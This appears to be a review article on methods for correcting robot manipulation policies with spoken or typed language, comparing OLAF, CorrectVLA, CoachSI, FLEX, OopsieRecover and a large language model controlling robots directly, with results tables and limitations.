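This works only if the low-level policy can carry out the remark. Shi and colleagues therefore had operators record corrections as well as ordinary steps, saying each one aloud before performing it. The robot's success rate was far from perfect even when a person corrected it live, and the fine-tuned robot came close to that rate, so further improvement would have to come mainly from better movements.

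### OLAF: turning a remark into a movement

A year earlier, *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had used remarks to change the movements themselves. In its system, OLAF, a person stops the robot and types what it should have done. People usually take a second or two to react, so OLAF assumes the mistake happened just before the stop.

GPT-4 receives the remark, the numerical positions of the gripper and the objects, and a list of small movements, such as left, right, up and down, and chooses the movement that best fits the remark. OLAF adds this movement to each of the robot's actions just before the stop and trains the policy to imitate the edited recording. If the table-setting arm drifts to the right of the cup and the person types "you should move left to reach the cup", the edited recording shows the arm moving further left at that moment,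 while a takeover would show only how to recover after the drift.

These are the average success rates on four simulated tasks, trained without takeovers.

| How the robot's recordings were edited | Success |
|---|---|
| No editing | 46% |
| GPT-4 chose a movement without a remark | 55% |
| GPT-4 had a short remark, such as "move closer to the cup" | 57% |
| GPT-4 had a remark that gave a direction | 64% |

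More than half of the total gain came without any remark, because GPT-4 could work out from the coordinates where the gripper should go. Short remarks added little, and directions added more. On a physical arm, OLAF raised success from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another. It isn't clear how much the remarks contributed to those gains, because people also took over during the tests and there was no version without remarks.

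OLAF also needs the position of every object, which required a separate vision system on the physical arm. OLAF improved by less than two points on Sirius, an imitation method that already gives less weight to the moments before a human takes over.

### Four ways to fail

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which failures a sentence can correct without changing the policy. They tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. One annotator then sorted the instructions that had led to at least one failure, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5.

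| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle bowl on the table | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches for the right object but stops a few centimetres short | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

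The two models showed similar proportions of each kind of failure, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one design. But both had trained on the same 40 tasks, and nobody checked the annotator's labels. The line between the first two kinds of failure also depends on the instruction. Picking the wrong object counts as a misunderstanding if the instruction says "the middle bowl" and as a perception failure if it names the object directly.

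### CorrectVLA: a sentence becomes a push

CorrectVLA, the correction method from the same project, handles only execution misalignment. A person watches a video of a failed attempt and writes one sentence. GPT-5 mini converts it into a direction, a size and a time window. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward push of size "more" that lasts from the first second to the second. The system adds the push to whatever the policy does:

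new action = policy's action + w · φ(t)

The weight w sets the direction and size of the push. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1. The function φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window, so the push starts and stops gradually. If the policy outputs a downward move of 0.1 and w is 0.6 downwards, the robot moves down by 0.7 when the push is strongest.

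The push only has to move the robot to a position from which the policy can finish the task. In one simulated task, π0.5 had to put a bowl in a drawer but got stuck at the drawer until time ran out at 13.3 seconds. A downward push during the first half-second was enough for it to succeed.

A push can make a reach three centimetres longer, but it can't change which bowl the policy chooses. If the arm is heading for the wrong bowl, the policy will probably return to it when the push ends, because the instruction hasn't changed. If the policy has abandoned the second step of a task, there is no movement for the push to adjust. These limits come from turning language into a push rather than from language itself, since "Take the other bowl" is a clear sentence. Because of these limits, more than 70% of the failing instructions could not be corrected with a push.

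The robot also has to make a similar error each time, because CorrectVLA reuses one sentence for every attempt at a task. CorrectVLA recovered nine of ten failures in one version of the bowl-and-drawer task, but did worst at closing a drawer, where the robot failed differently each time.

### What the pushes recovered

On simulated tasks that π0.5 had trained on, CorrectVLA recovered 65 of 139 failures and raised overall success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On unfamiliar tasks, it recovered 33 of 328 failures and raised success from 27.1% to 34.4%. Those 33 were about half of the 64 failures that came from execution misalignment.

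The simulated results count only the failures that Kwon and colleagues replayed with the push. To see whether a correction helps overall, they also consider the attempts that it spoils:

gain = p · (share of failures recovered) − (1 − p) · (share of successes spoiled)

Here p is the policy's failure rate. When they used a correction in all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures. The gain was 0.18 · 5/9 − 0.82 · 8/41 = −0.06, or three fewer successes in 50 attempts. Some of the failed attempts might also have succeeded on a second try without a correction, which the project didn't test.

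In tests on a physical arm, the researchers moved the arm's base, which made a previously reliable policy miss its grasps. They used the push in every trial, so the results include any trials it caused to fail.

| Task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a familiar object, first setting | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick and place a familiar object, second setting | 10/30 | 30/30 |
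| Pick and place a new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Fold a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stack boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for a run of ten trials. The robot completed at most one step of folding the shirt or stacking the boxes, and a push couldn't make it continue.

The improvement in picking is too large to be luck, but moving the base is an unusually favourable test. It made the arm miss in a similar way each time within a run, so a constant adjustment to the arm's movements might have fixed the problem. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare their method with one. They also wrote all the corrections themselves, and they had chosen how far "slightly", "more" and "much" move the arm, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

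CorrectVLA doesn't learn anything from the sentence. The policy makes the same mistake again once the correction stops, and every new task or change in the workspace needs another sentence.

### CoachSI: naming the next step

A push can't help a robot that has stopped partway through a task, but an instruction can if the policy can already follow it. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, used a vision-language model to give such instructions in simulated kitchens, with no human participants.

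Two general-purpose policies succeeded at 79% and 86% of single-skill tasks, such as opening a cabinet. On tasks that combined several skills, they often stalled, making no progress for 320 steps. After a stall, 97% of continuations made no progress in the next 320 steps either.

Tao and colleagues restarted the simulation from 500 stalled moments and replaced the full instruction with the next step. For example, if the task was to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove, and the croissant was already in the pan, they told the robot to turn on the burner. This made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task, but the success rate rose only 10.5 percentage points, from roughly 3% to 13%, so the policies stayed stuck in most cases. Rewording the full instruction made almost no difference, and naming the wrong step reduced success.

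In these tests, a program that could read the simulator's data always named the correct step. The researchers then gave the job to Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model not specially trained for it. The model saw only the camera images and chose from a prepared list of steps. On a subset of 261 stalled moments, it achieved 91% of the gain achieved with the program.

CoachSI uses the coach to produce training data:

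1. The coach watches the policy attempt a task and chooses its instruction every few movements.
2. The system keeps only the successful attempts.
3. It replaces the coach's instructions in those recordings with the original instruction for the whole task.
4. It fine-tunes the policy on these recordings, mixed with human demonstrations.

The third step teaches the policy to continue without a coach. When the researchers left the coach's instructions in the recordings, success after training was 51.7% instead of 59.3%.

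The fine-tuned model was a world action model, a policy that predicts both video of what will happen and the robot's actions. Training changed only the part that predicts video, so the policy learned what should happen next without any change to the part that produces movements. The table shows success on 18 long tasks in unfamiliar kitchens. All the fine-tuned policies had the same amount of training data.

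| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
| Original policy with the coach switched on during the test | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned with more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned on successes with a coach that saw camera images | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successes with a coach that read object positions as text | 59.3% |

The best result depended on information that isn't available in a real kitchen, so 56.8% is a better guide to what a robot with cameras might achieve. A second training run reduced the best version's average lead over self-collected successes from 7.3 points to 5.5.

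Coaching helped because it produced successes that the policy couldn't reach alone. A third of the coached successes began in situations where the policy had failed by itself. The success rate for filling a kettle rose from 18% to 70%.

### Why the coach did harm when it stayed on

Switching the coach on during the test lowered success by 5.5 points, to 41.9%, even though the coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the policy failed alone. Those rescues should have added about 15 points, so the coached policy must have lost about 21 points by failing at more than two-fifths of the tasks that it could complete alone. Some of those losses were probably chance, but Tao and colleagues also found that the coach redirected attempts that were going well.

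The coach made 43 choices in an average attempt. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 11% of attempts would avoid a wrong instruction. During data collection, the system discarded attempts that the coach spoiled, so they wasted only computing time, but during the test such attempts counted as failures.

A more selective coach might avoid this problem. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* trains a network to predict from the first camera image how much a new instruction will help. The system changes the instruction only if this prediction exceeds a threshold, which is set above most of the predictions for situations where new instructions did harm. If the threshold is above 90% of those predictions, the system should keep the original instruction in about 90% of new situations where changing it would do harm. This guarantee holds only if the new situations resemble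 the ones used to set the threshold.

The project also shows why a sensible instruction can fail: two instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce very different movements, and no instruction can produce a skill that the policy lacks. A version that learned only to describe what a successful robot was doing improved the policy in familiar scenes but made it worse in unfamiliar ones.

### FLEX: what else does the remark apply to?

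CoachSI teaches a policy the order of steps in particular tasks, but a remark about safety or taste should apply more widely. If someone tells the table-setting arm not to put a cup near the edge, they probably don't want a glass there either.

FLEX, which researchers at MIT and New York University published in October, tries to work out this wider meaning. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot whose reward, as in the work of Sadigh and colleagues, is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from a particular object. The robot gets the features from language and their weights from demonstrations. Suppose an arm carries coffee across a table and its owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model GPT-4o adds distance from the laptop to the list of features, generalises this to distance from all electronic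 devices, and removes an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. If a phone appears on the table the next day, the robot avoids it without another correction.

The researchers tested the method in a simple grid world with obstacles such as hot appliances. A score of 1 means the best possible route, and 0 means the worst.

| Method | Correction requires only adding | Correction requires only generalising | Correction requires all three edits |
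|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Adds features only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Removes features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

A simulated arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed after each one. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

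Twelve people then taught the simulated arm by typing corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended effects than the method that only adds features. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, which nobody corrected while it was moving, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

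In the tests, participants had to teach commonsense preferences that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a bowling ball away from glass. A language model can easily predict how far such rules extend. It may predict wrongly if the owner wants the cup beside the laptop because they work there, and the researchers acknowledge that unusual preferences are a weakness. FLEX also doesn't represent how much something matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect once distance from the laptop is on the list. CorrectVLA, by contrast, can change the size of a movement but can't represent a laptop.

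### A rule from a takeover and a reason

FLEX plans the whole movement from its reward. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, add a reusable rule to an existing vision-language-action model instead. A person takes over when the robot makes a mistake and explains the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the takeover and the explanation into a small program:

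cost = gate · (correction cost + λ · task cost)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, for example while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. The correction cost rises as the mug tilts. The task cost, weighted by λ, discourages the robot from keeping the mug upright by never putting it down. At each moment, the policy proposes several movements, and the system chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

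With five to eight corrections per task, physical robots completed 61.0% of the work on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. The rules also worked with new objects and in new scenes. The system chooses among the policy's proposals, so unlike CorrectVLA's push, it can't produce a movement that the policy never suggests.

The rule triggers at the smallest violation recorded just before any takeover, so it would have triggered in every recorded case. However, one overcautious person could make it trigger too often.

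### Can a model replace the person?

Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the failure videos they had watched and asked it for the same kind of correction. It recovered none of the failures, even with up to ten attempts at each. In CoachSI, another general-purpose model did nearly as well as a perfect coach. The two studies used different models and required them to supply different information.

For the croissant task, the coach could say to put the croissant in the pan, say to turn on the burner, or keep the original instruction. Choosing among these three answers takes at most 1.6 bits, and the camera image shows whether the croissant is in the pan. CorrectVLA offers seven kinds of movement, two directions and three sizes, which makes 42 combinations. With 26 half-second windows in a 13-second attempt, there are 1,092 possible pushes, or about 10 bits. Several neighbouring pushes may work,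 so the model doesn't have to find one exact answer, but it still has to judge from a video how far the gripper missed, how large a push would correct the miss, and when to apply it.

OLAF made this easier by giving GPT-4 exact coordinates and asking only for a direction. Yell At Your Robot instead asked GPT-4V to choose commands for packing the bag from images alone. GPT-4V told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table, and to release a sponge that was still mostly outside the bag. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and today's models are much better at interpreting images. GPT-5 mini's failure is also weak evidence of what the best current models could do, because it is a small model and was given a simple prompt.

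Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show a similar difference between understanding a task and controlling a movement. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the model control simulated robots directly. At each turn, it received three camera images and output a new position for the grippers, and ordinary software carried out the movement. Across 42 tasks, it succeeded more often on average than any of the 40 specialised robot policies on a public leaderboard. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of those policies.

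| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra also received a written description of each task, which the specialised policies did not, so the comparison isn't entirely equal. In a tile-matching game, it could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while the best specialised policy succeeded 90% of the time. Even when its plan seemed right, it got the lift height, the approach angle or the timing of corrections wrong. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots after the model's commands damaged equipment.

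Seeing the result of each movement helped the model. When the researchers shifted every movement by a random distance, averaging 10 centimetres, the model still picked up the object in three of eight scenes by trying again and adjusting. Correcting a robot step by step is therefore easier for a model than specifying a single push in advance.

Training the policy to respond to a model's remarks can also reduce the need for precise numbers in those remarks. In the RoboThink experiments, the policy learned how far to move in response to written feedback, so the feedback didn't have to specify the distance.

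None of these models had to learn what a particular person wanted. The simulator defined success in CoachSI, and the researchers chose the preferences in FLEX. An image can show a coach that the croissant is in the pan, but not that the owner of the table-setting arm likes the cup on the left.
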